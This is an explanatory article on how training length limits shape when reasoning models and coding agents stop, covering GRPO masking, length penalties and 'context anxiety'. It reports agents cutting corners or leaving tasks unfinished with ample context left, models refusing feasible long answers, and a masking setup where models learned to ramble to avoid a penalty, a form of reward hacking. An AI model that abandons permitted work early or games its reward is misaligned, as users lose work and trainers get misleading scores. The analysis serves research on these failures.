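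The researchers then placed a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects fell off the table just as often, but no run ended with an object out of reach. This was almost guaranteed, since the shelf makes every fall recoverable, but it confirms that the agents were failing because they could not undo a mistake. The zero for agents with resets does not show that the same policy would be safe in a long run, because a reset limits how long an agent has to get into trouble.

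Shaik and Venkataraman give the arithmetic. If an agent has a probability ε of making an irreversible mistake on each step, its chance of avoiding one for t steps is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

If ε = 0.001, the chance of avoiding the mistake is 74% over 300 steps but only 0.005% over 10,000. Correct values and wider experience can lower ε, but if any constant risk remains, the agent will eventually make the mistake. Some agents can learn to avoid the danger altogether. In a navigation task with a trap that pulled the agent in, an agent that planned with a learned model of its environment found a fast route across and stopped getting caught.

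On real robots, researchers often automate the resets instead of removing them. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier systems that learned to undo their own work, or chained tasks together so that each one ended where the next began. *ENPIRE* (2026) had AI coding agents write the reset routines. For a robot that practised inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, the routine located the board, gripped the card, pulled it out and carried it back to a parking position. This lets the robot practise without a person standing by, but each attempt still begins where the routine leaves the card. If the robot later has to work without the routine, it may have to handle a badly placed card for the first time.

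## Do reasoning models stop improving at the length they were trained on?

Hopper keeps hopping when nobody resets it because it can't end its own run, but a language model ends its run by writing a marker that means it has finished. If a training limit taught the model to finish early, raising the limit later may have no effect.

This matters most for reasoning models, language models that write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Trainers limit the length of this working because long texts are slow and expensive to generate, but users may later allow much more. In experiments so far, models trained in the usual way have gained little or nothing from working beyond their training limit, but models that reason in short stretches have kept improving far past it.

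### Eight answers to one problem

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, describe a typical training setup. The model writes eight answers to the same mathematics problem. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and finishes within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

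$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The result, A, is called the advantage. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose three answers are correct, two are wrong and three hit the limit. The average reward is 3/8, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77.

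GRPO is simpler than PPO because it does not learn a value function, but this rules out partial-episode bootstrapping. Without a value function, the algorithm has no estimate of how an answer cut off at the limit would have turned out. A trainer could estimate this by letting the model finish the answer several times, but that would use the tokens the limit was meant to save.

Scoring an unfinished answer as 0 treats the time-out as a terminal state, which is harsher for a reasoning model than for a walking robot. A robot that times out keeps the rewards it has already received. The model is rewarded only for its final answer, so it gets nothing if it times out, even if its reasoning was sound and one line from the end.

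The model may also be able to detect that a time-out is near, even if the prompt doesn't mention a budget, because its input at each step includes everything it has written so far. With a training limit of 24K tokens, a model that has written 23K should give the best answer it has. If it does the same when a user allows 100K, it stops too soon.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, argue that this kind of reward encourages models to stop near the training limit even when they have more room. They also say that when a model continues past the limit, the text is longer than any in training and the reasoning often becomes repetitive. Robots had the same two problems, wrong values and unfamiliar states.

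### Finishing sooner or reasoning better

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that when unfinished answers earn nothing, the expected reward for a problem is a product:

$$\text{expected reward} = P(\text{finishes in time}) \times P(\text{correct, if it finishes})$$

Training can raise either factor, even if that lowers the other. If 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are correct, the average reward is 0.42. If the model shortens its answers so that 90% finish but only 60% of those are correct, the average rises to 0.54.

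He and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model under an 8K limit. At first, about 40% of its answers hit the limit. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose because more answers finished, but accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. It then began to recover. The fall does not prove that the reasoning got worse, because the answers that newly finished in time may have been to harder problems.

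The model kept giving shorter answers when the training limit no longer applied. After the 8K stage, He and colleagues tested it with a 32K limit on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. Its answers averaged 5.4K tokens, compared with 12.5K before training, but were about as accurate, so most of what it had learned to leave out was unnecessary. When the researchers raised the limit in later training stages, both length and accuracy increased.

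In Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a stage with an 8K-token limit shortened a 7B model's answers in training from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 and initially lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%. After a further stage at 16K, the model reached 56.7%, while one that had skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. The researchers suspect that learning to be concise under the short limit left the model more room for hard problems later.

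### Leaving unfinished answers out

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that scoring unfinished answers as failures can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. One remedy it tests is overlong filtering, also called masking, which leaves unfinished answers out of the training update.

Like bootstrapping, masking no longer treats a time-out as a failure, but it doesn't replace the zero with an estimate of what comes next. Suppose the three unfinished answers in the group of eight would have had a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being correct if the model had continued. The table shows each answer's advantage under four treatments. He and colleagues tested both versions of masking, one that leaves unfinished answers out of the group average and one that keeps them in it as zeros. The last column is hypothetical because GRPO doesn't estimate these chances.

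| Answer | Scored as a failure | Masked, left out of average | Masked, kept in average | Bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (three answers) | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| Wrong (two answers) | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.77 | −1.28 |
| Unfinished, 90% chance | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | +0.77 |
| Unfinished, 50% chance | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Unfinished, 10% chance | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |

Bootstrapping would encourage the promising long answer and discourage the hopeless one. With masking, the model learns nothing from either. It learns only from answers that finished within the limit, so it is still never rewarded for reasoning past that limit.

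Masking can also waste a rare success. Suppose one of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and the other seven hit the limit. If those seven count as failures, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65. If they are left out of the average, the correct answer is compared only with itself, and the model learns nothing from it.

Masking also lets the model avoid a penalty by not finishing, since the table gives a wrong answer a negative advantage and an unfinished one an advantage of zero. On a problem it can't solve, the model therefore does better to ramble until it hits the limit than to give a wrong answer. This may explain why, when He and colleagues left unfinished answers out of the average, finished answers became more accurate but more and more answers hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, which means earning a better score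 without doing the task better. The version that kept unfinished answers in the average had effects between those of full masking and no masking.

### Making length cost a little at a time

*DAPO* also proposes a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit. If L is the length of the answer, the penalty is

$$R_{length} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

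Training adds this length penalty to the usual reward, which in *DAPO* is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, gets 0.5. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

The penalty only adds a gradual decline in reward before the limit, where the reward still drops suddenly. An answer cut off there earns −2 because it counts as wrong and also receives the full penalty. Running out of room can still lower the reward for an otherwise correct answer by 2 points, as it would without the penalty. The penalty is even further from bootstrapping than masking is, because it penalizes length itself. It encourages a model that can judge how much it has written to finish by 16,384 tokens, even on problems where more reasoning would have helped.

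### Does masking help?

*DAPO* reports that masking raised a 32B model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and that the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

He et al. found no benefit from masking. They trained 7B models under an 8K-token limit with each version of masking and with none, and all the models reached the same accuracy when tested at 32K. The model trained without masking used fewer tokens to reach that accuracy, so they left masking out of their final method.

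Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the documentation for a programming model, credits masking with a different benefit, letting the model make use of a longer limit than it had in training. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the model first at 16K and then at 32K, and tested the best version from the second stage at 64K. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 57.9% at 32K to 60.6% at 64K. The model they started from scored 53.0% at both lengths.

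This comparison can't show that masking caused the gain, because the starting model had none of DeepCoder's reinforcement learning. When both models had only 16K tokens, DeepCoder scored 45.6%, below the starting model's 50.2%. Agentica attributes this to DeepCoder's longer answers, which often hit that limit.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia compared training with and without masking. Masking helped at an 8K-token limit, where about 30% of answers were initially cut off. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better. They then tested both 32K models at twice that limit.

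| Test | Masked, 32K | Masked, 64K | Unmasked, 32K | Unmasked, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 45.7% | 48.0% | 48.7% |

The unmasked model scored higher on every test at both lengths, a result that Liu and colleagues at Nvidia contrast with DeepCoder's claim. But the masked model gained more from the longer limit on three of the four tests. On AIME 2025, for example, it gained 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the unmasked model. Masking may therefore help a model benefit from a longer limit without raising its score above the unmasked model's.

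The 0.9-point difference between the two gains could be noise. The researchers estimate that an AIME 2024 score, averaged over 64 runs, has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the figure is similar for AIME 2025, the difference between the gains, which depends on four scores, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Both models had also trained with masking in the earlier stages, so the comparison covers only the last stage.

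A larger gain from raising the limit also doesn't necessarily mean better long reasoning. Raising the limit can help only with answers that the old limit would have cut off. A model that writes longer answers has more of these, so it can gain more. The unmasked model wrote more concisely, so it had less to gain.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Alibaba, offers a reason why masking helps less as the limit rises. The researchers trained 8B models and found that masking helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens but much less at 20K. Many of the answers cut off at 8K contained reasonable work that needed more room, while those cut off at 20K were more often repetitive text that would never have ended. A score of zero is about right for such text, so masking it has less benefit.

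This doesn't explain why masking at 8K helped in these two experiments but not in He and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba found that masking reduced the proportion of unfinished answers that were endless repetition, while He and colleagues found that it increased the number of unfinished answers. Both can be true, since a model may run out of room more often while repeating itself less.

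### Reasoning in short stretches

A trainer can also change what happens at the limit, so that reaching it no longer ends the reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues let a 1.5B model write up to 8K tokens and then clear its context, keeping only the problem, a short piece from the beginning and the last 4K tokens. The model continues from there for another 4K tokens, and the process repeats. In training, it could do this four times, for a total of

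$$8\text{K} + 4 \times 4\text{K} = 24\text{K tokens}$$

Two comparison models were trained to reason in one unbroken text, under limits of 8K and 24K tokens. On mathematics competition problems, each improved with more room up to its training limit and then levelled off. The model that reasoned in stretches kept improving up to 128K tokens, more than five times its training limit. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140K tokens.

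The ordinary models may have stopped early because of their training, continued without making progress, or already finished nearly all their answers within the limit. Any of these would flatten the accuracy curve, so the curve does not show which happened.

The method removes most of the information the model could use to judge how much it has written. After the first stretch, its context always contains the problem followed by a few thousand tokens of recent reasoning, whether it has written 20K tokens in total or 100K. The model therefore can't infer the total from the length of the text it carries over, but that text might still contain clues, such as a remark that it has already tried five approaches.

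Training still gave no reward to answers that hit the 24K total. Because the model had little information about how close it was to that limit, any pressure to finish had to affect all the later stretches rather than just the last one, as with a robot that has no clock. Unfamiliar states are also less of a problem, because the text the model processes at 100K tokens is much like the text in training, just as Hopper's postures recur however long it hops.

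Reasoning in stretches also means that training on longer answers takes less compute, because the model never has to process the whole text at once. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with answers averaging about 95K tokens would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 27 months for ordinary reasoning. They trained their 24K model for another 150 steps with a 96K limit and harder problems. The resulting model matched or beat the 24K model's scores at 128K, and its answers to AIME problems averaged around 40K tokens. Raising the training limit was therefore still useful, even for a model that could already reason well past its old limit.

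Wu and colleagues use summaries instead of recent text. Their 4B model reasons for a while, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. They trained it with a budget of 16K tokens. On problems from the November 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, its accuracy rose from 40% with 16K tokens to nearly 70% with 512K, 32 times the training budget. Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods, which kept all the reasoning in one text, usually stopped improving at three or four times the training budget.

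On another set of olympiad problems, the model's accuracy rose from 41% at 16K to 58% at 256K. This beat the 235B version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with ordinary reasoning, although the smaller model had the advantage of a different procedure and a very large budget.

In this method, the operator decides how many rounds of reasoning to run. The model can end a round but not the whole process, so it can't stop after 16K tokens. The result shows that a model trained with a short budget can use a long one well, but not that it would keep going if it could stop.

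### Does a longer text make a model stop sooner?

Before any further training, Aghajohari and colleagues ran their 1.5B model in stretches of 4K and 8K tokens. With ordinary reasoning, its performance levelled off at 32K tokens, the maximum length its developer recommends. It kept improving for longest in 4K stretches. The researchers guess that the model may reason for longer in short stretches because, with no sign that the system is deleting its earlier text, it "appears to perceive more headroom" and so ends its answer less often.

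They did not test this hypothesis. They also suggest that models may think better in short contexts because most of the models' initial training text was short. That could make a model more accurate even if it had no sense of how much room was left.

One way to test the idea is to lengthen the text without changing the reasoning and see whether the model stops sooner. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, did almost this with much larger models. They placed a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem, or posed it after an unrelated problem in the same conversation. Such changes shortened the reasoning by up to 74% on average. The table shows the effect of the Shakespeare passage on 400 olympiad problems.

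| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

The models did not seem confused. When Rodionov and colleagues read one 32B model's reasoning, they found only brief remarks that the extra text was irrelevant. On a set of easier problems, this model reached its first possible answer in 12% fewer tokens, but it wrote 36% less afterward, when it would usually check its work.

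They then took reasoning that this model had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of extra text in front of the problem. With no extra text, the model finished reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. This rose to 26% with 128 extra tokens and 46% with 16K. The word "wait", which often introduces a recheck, became about half as common. The reasoning before the cut was the same in each case, so the extra text must have caused the difference.

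This fits the idea that a model treats a long text as a sign that it is time to finish, which would also help explain why clearing the context keeps a model reasoning. But other results cast doubt on whether the models estimate how much room they have left. A few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, although they hardly reduce the space available to a model that routinely writes tens of thousands. The extra text may affect the models in some other way, for example by making them less likely to double-check.

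Reinforcement learning with a length limit can't be the whole cause either. Rodionov and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3, a 7B model, from successive stages of training. The Shakespeare text shortened the final version's reasoning by 22%, and that of an earlier version, trained only to imitate written examples, by 29%. The earlier version may have learned when to stop from those examples, but it had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

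None of these studies trained a large model under different limits and compared how it used extra tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the computing power to train one, but they ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a 30B version of Qwen3 in 16K-token stretches without further training. Both models did about as well this way as with ordinary reasoning, and both improved with more tokens under either method, though Qwen3 improved less. Reasoning in stretches did worse on large crossword puzzles, where the model has to remember words it has already filled in. Clearing the text can therefore remove information the model needs, along with the cue to how long it has been reasoning.

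## Why do language-model agents wrap up early with room to spare?

A language-model agent that stops too soon can leave a whole project half finished, whereas a reasoning model may get one answer wrong. An agent works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and a program called the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's context window, the text the model can process at once. The window can fill up after hours of work.

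If the context window is about to run out and the agent can't continue afterward, it should save its notes and finish what it can, just as Hopper should dive shortly before step 300. But some agents have done this with plenty of room left, or when the harness would have let them continue. This is informally called context anxiety, a name that *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The term describes what a model does and writes, without implying anything about feelings.

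### Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its window

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports Cognition's finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked differently as its context window filled. Near the limit, the model began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions in order to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks undone because it underestimated the space it had left, even when there was plenty. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained and gave its wrong estimates as very precise figures.

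Cognition also found a workaround. Sonnet 4.5 normally had a context window of 200,000 tokens, but some customers could switch on a test version with a window of 1 million. Cognition switched it on but still capped use at 200,000 tokens. According to the company, this restored the model's normal behavior and removed the shortcuts.

### How a model learns how many tokens remain

The workaround makes sense because Sonnet 4.5 receives a running count of its remaining tokens. According to an early edition of Anthropic's *Context windows*, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, they also receive an update, for example that they have used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and have 165,000 left. The stated total is 200,000 for most users, 500,000 for business users of Anthropic's chat service, and 1 million for customers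 with the larger window.

Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a time-aware agent with an explicit clock. After 150,000 tokens of work, the clock would show 50,000 tokens left in the standard mode and 850,000 in the larger one. Under Cognition's cap, it would never fall below 800,000. Rudin and colleagues similarly held a walking robot's clock constant.

This is close to a controlled comparison, because the conversations could be equally long in both modes while the stated remaining context differed. It suggests that the stated number mattered, not just the amount of text. But Nolan's article gives no success rates or numbers of runs, and the larger-window mode may have differed in other ways. The article also doesn't explain why the model would underestimate a number it receives after every tool call.

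Anthropic states in its documentation that it trained these models to use the count of their remaining tokens to persist with a task until the very end. It compares a model without the count to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. In Cognition's experience, however, the model with the count ended tasks too early.

### Compaction and context resets

A harness can let an agent's work continue beyond a single context window. One method, compaction, replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Another, a context reset, clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps.

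An engineer at Anthropic tried both compaction and context resets in a harness that built complete applications over several hours. With Sonnet 4.5, compaction was not enough, because the agent did not start fresh and could still wrap up early. Context resets became essential, although they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added delays.

A compacted summary might carry over signs of the earlier rush, such as a shortened task list or a remark that the work is nearly done. Anthropic did not test this. Resets also address models' tendency to lose track of long tasks as the window fills, so the improvement from resets doesn't show how much harm wrapping up early was doing.

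The engineer later switched to Claude Opus 4.5, which had largely stopped wrapping up early, and dropped the resets. Each agent then ran in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

Anthropic may have trained the habit out, but some or all of the difference could also be due to whether the model could see a countdown. A later edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the models that receive the token count as Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but not Opus 4.5. The engineer may therefore have compared a model that could see a countdown with one that could not. Neither of Anthropic's accounts discusses this possibility.

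### Prompts against stopping early

In guidance from the Sonnet 4.5 period, Anthropic warned developers that Claude might naturally try to wrap up as it approached the context limit. For agents whose harness compacts the conversation, Anthropic supplied a prompt telling the model that compaction will let it continue indefinitely. The prompt also instructs the model to save its progress near the limit and not to "stop tasks early due to token budget concerns".

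The prompt describes the end of the window as an interruption after which the work continues, much as partial-episode bootstrapping does during training. But a prompt gives the model new information without changing its policy, so it works only as well as the model follows it.

Anthropic stopped giving its newer models the automatic count. The later edition of *Context windows* says that Opus 4.7 and its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not receive it, though developers can still set an explicit budget for them. The December 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the feature, which conflicts with the longer list. It also says that Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

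Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in which the model still tries to wrap up early, deep into a very long session. It may suggest starting a new session, offer to summarize and hand over, or trim its own work. The most common trigger is a visible countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic therefore advises developers to hide such counts where they can, and otherwise to add a reassurance that begins "You have ample context remaining."

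Newer models also stop early in ways that may have little to do with tokens. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a separate section on turns that end with a promise, such as "I'll now run X", instead of the action itself. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same behavior in the next version, along with unnecessary requests for permission. Its recommended prompt tells the model not to stop on account of the session's length, but the guide attributes much of the prompt's effect to its opening, which says that the model is working autonomously and the user is not watching. This suggests that the model often stops to wait for a reply, as it would in an ordinary conversation.

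As of December 2026, *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" among the topics in its guide to Fable 5.2, and early stopping in long agent prompts among those for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic gives no rates for any of these models, so readers can't tell from its guides how much less common the problem has become. The models can work for a long time. *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, reports that Cognition now trusts Fable 5 to work through the night.

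### Six models and the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion and colleagues carried out a more systematic study, using a puzzle whose answer has a known length. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

$$2^n - 1$$

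moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and twelve take 4,095.

The researchers gave each of six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and asked for every move to be written out. Of the 1,620 planned runs, 1,585 were usable. A language-model judge then searched each model's reasoning for remarks that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers attributed failed runs with such remarks to context anxiety and the other failures to a lack of ability.

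| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Approximate tokens needed to write the 12-disk answer | Share of failures classed as anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | 53,000 | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | 102,000 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 53,000 | 5.1% |

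The third column multiplies 4,095 moves by the paper's estimate of tokens per move, about 25 for Claude models and 13 for the others. The paper states that every answer fits within the limits, but by its own estimates the 12-disk answer does not fit for either Claude model, so a Claude model was right to decline to write it out. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for the answer but only about 7,000 tokens left for reasoning.

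This matters most for Sonnet 3.7. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, about 35% of its failures were on 12-disk problems, and it refused nearly all of the hardest problems. If it refused every 12-disk problem, anxiety would account for about 59% of its remaining failures, rather than 73.4%. That share is still high, and the answers to those remaining problems would have fit within the token limit. A ten-disk answer takes a Claude model only about 26,000 of its 64,000 tokens.

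Sonnet 4.5, which made context anxiety well known, has one of the lowest shares in the table. The two findings are compatible because they concern different behavior. Cognition saw an agent hurry at the end of a long job, while Igbinedion and colleagues looked for models that balked at writing a long list. Their puzzle took a single reply with no tool calls, so Sonnet 4.5 would have received its total budget at the start but no countdown.

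### What the judge detects

The method detects what a model writes about length, which may not be why it failed. A model can write that the answer is very long and then make an ordinary mistake. The researchers acknowledge that a model can also stop without giving a reason, in which case the judge misses it.

To check the judging, Igbinedion and colleagues repeated it with a panel of six models, whose pairwise agreement was 77.9%, and had three people label 50 of the reasoning texts. Agreement measured by kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 among the people and 0.42 between their consensus and the panel. Compared with that consensus, the panel wrongly flagged anxiety in 21.2% of the texts without it and missed it in 20.0% of the texts with it.

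These error rates must vary between models, or differ between the panel and the single judge used for the main results. A judge that wrongly flagged 21% of texts would find anxiety in at least 21% of any model's failures, even if that model never expressed any, but three of the six models have lower shares. The large gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

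People find it hard to agree on what counts as context anxiety, which is another reason to be cautious about the concept. For example, a remark such as "this will take 1,023 moves, so I must be systematic" could express worry or good planning.

### Do the worried models overestimate the work?

The researchers suspected that models give up because they expect an answer to need more tokens than it does. To test this, they showed each model its own solution and asked how many tokens the final answer had taken. They then calculated

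$$T = \frac{\text{estimated tokens}}{\text{actual tokens}}$$

When the judge had found anxiety, the models overestimated by about 24%. Otherwise they underestimated by 19%.

The models made these estimates after answering, so the estimates can't show what the models would have predicted before they gave up. A model that had abandoned the puzzle was also estimating the length of whatever it wrote instead of a full solution. Overestimating the length of a short refusal by 24% would reveal little about how the model forecasts the length of a list of 1,023 moves.

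An error of this size would also be too small to explain most refusals. At ten disks, the answer takes about 13,000 tokens for the non-Claude models. A 24% overestimate raises that to 16,500, about a quarter of the smallest output limit. For the Claude models, the same error raises the estimate from 26,000 to 32,000 tokens, half of their limit. For arithmetic to make a model give up, the error would have to be much larger, or the model would have to misjudge the limit as well. Cognition's account of Sonnet 4.5 suggests that models misjudge the limit, since that model underestimated the room it had left.

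### Does the worry cause the failures?

Runs with detected anxiety were less accurate. To allow for differences between models and puzzle sizes, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the equation

$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here Y is the accuracy of model m on problem i with d disks, and C indicates whether the judge found anxiety. The term μ adjusts for how good each model is overall, γ adjusts for how hard each puzzle size is, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of β was −0.153, so accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the judge found anxiety.

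This is a correlation, and part of it follows from the definitions, since a model that refuses to write out the answer can't be correct. The equation also assumes that each extra disk lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy puzzles and 10% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 50%. If A mentions length on every hard puzzle and B never does, the equation gives a β of −0.40, even if the remarks have no effect on accuracy. In the study, all six models solved nearly every 4-disk puzzle, but at 8 disks their accuracy ranged from 22% to 61%.

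Correct answers to the Tower of Hanoi were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer when anxiety was detected than when it wasn't. The researchers interpret this as a loss of efficiency, but longer reasoning could also lead to more detected anxiety, because it gives a model more opportunities to mention length. Incorrect answers were also longer when anxiety was detected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models mostly quit before making a real attempt.

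Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the study with a different task, finding the shortest path across a grid with obstacles. Accuracy was again lower when the judge found anxiety, but this time the correct answers were shorter. They describe the two sets of results as similar, even though the effect on length reversed. If anxiety about space lengthens answers on one task and shortens them on another, length alone is a poor sign of it.

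The grid task is also a weak test of whether models stop early when an answer would be long. The paper's estimate that the largest grids need about 7,000 tokens assumes that the model redraws the grid after every move. But the prompt requires only a list of directions, and the shortest path on the largest grid has 24 moves.

### Training on examples without the worry

The researchers then trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to imitate the reasoning in correct solutions, some its own and some from stronger models, after removing every example in which the judge found anxiety. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. The rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.05 to 0.02 at three disks, from 0.28 to 0.12 at five, and from 0.63 to 0.34 at seven.

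Training a model to write without such remarks should lower the detected rate whether or not the model becomes more persistent. There is some evidence that this model did become more persistent, because its failed attempts now ran to as many as 38,000 tokens. The effect on accuracy is clearer as a count of problems solved. The last column shows a comparison model trained on correct solutions, including the anxious ones.

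| Problem | Solved before training, out of 30 | After training without anxious examples | After training on all correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Shortest path, 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortest path, 9 × 9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At seven disks, nearly halving the detected anxiety yielded one more correct answer. Persistence did not help much, apparently because the model lacked the ability to solve these puzzles. The gain on 5 × 5 grids was larger, but most of it also appeared in the comparison model, so it came mainly from training on correct solutions.

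The best evidence for removing anxious examples is at five disks, where the model trained without them solved 25 problems and the other trained model solved 14. Both models trained on the same amount of data. However, removing those examples probably also changed the mix of puzzle sizes and of models that wrote the solutions, since long puzzles and certain models produce more anxious examples. Those changes may account for some of the difference.

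### Which causes fit the evidence?

The best-supported trigger for agents wrapping up long jobs early is a visible token count. Cognition stopped the behavior by making the count larger, Anthropic says a countdown usually triggers it in Fable 5, and it diminished in a model that apparently received no count. None of these reports includes measurements, but they come from two companies and support the same explanation.

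A token count can't explain the refusals in the Hanoi study, because Sonnet 3.7 gave up most often and Anthropic doesn't list it among the models that receive one. The refusals don't follow the models' actual token limits either. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash had limits between 60,000 and 66,000 tokens, yet their shares of anxiety-driven failures were 66%, 42% and 5%. GPT-OSS-20B expressed anxiety on most seven-disk puzzles, even though the answers take only about 1,700 tokens.

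Imitation of human writing could explain this better. People seldom write out a thousand nearly identical lines; they give the first few, describe the pattern and note that the full list is too long to include. A language model first learns to write by imitating such text, so it may stop before reaching a length that people would find tedious, whatever its own limit. Rodionov and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 also suggest that the behavior begins before reinforcement learning, but none of these studies varied the human text that a model learned from.

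Some agents may stop early because the developer has chosen a low effort setting, which limits how much thinking and checking the model does. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* treats abandoning a large code revision partway through as a reason to raise that setting. Someone who saw only the unfinished revision could easily mistake low effort for context anxiety.

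### Could cut-offs in training be responsible?

There is a plausible route from time-outs in training to this habit. Suppose an agent has a draft program with a 50% chance of passing its final test. More work would raise that to 80%, but the agent might run out of tokens before submitting anything. If training scores an unfinished run as zero, the agent should continue only if

$$0.8 \times P(\text{finishes in time}) > 0.5$$

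that is, if it has at least a 62.5% chance of finishing. Because the agent can't predict exactly how many tokens the work will take, it has to leave a margin, and it will often stop with room to spare. This is a good policy under those rules. If the agent also underestimates its remaining tokens, as Cognition reported of Sonnet 4.5, the margin becomes larger than it needs to be.

When a harness compacts the conversation, the agent doesn't lose its work by running out of room, so it should continue. A policy that learned in training to leave a margin would still submit the draft at 50%. It would not have learned to hurry if training had treated the end of the window as an interruption. Length limits in training have made reasoning models finish sooner, but those models were answering single questions rather than managing long jobs.

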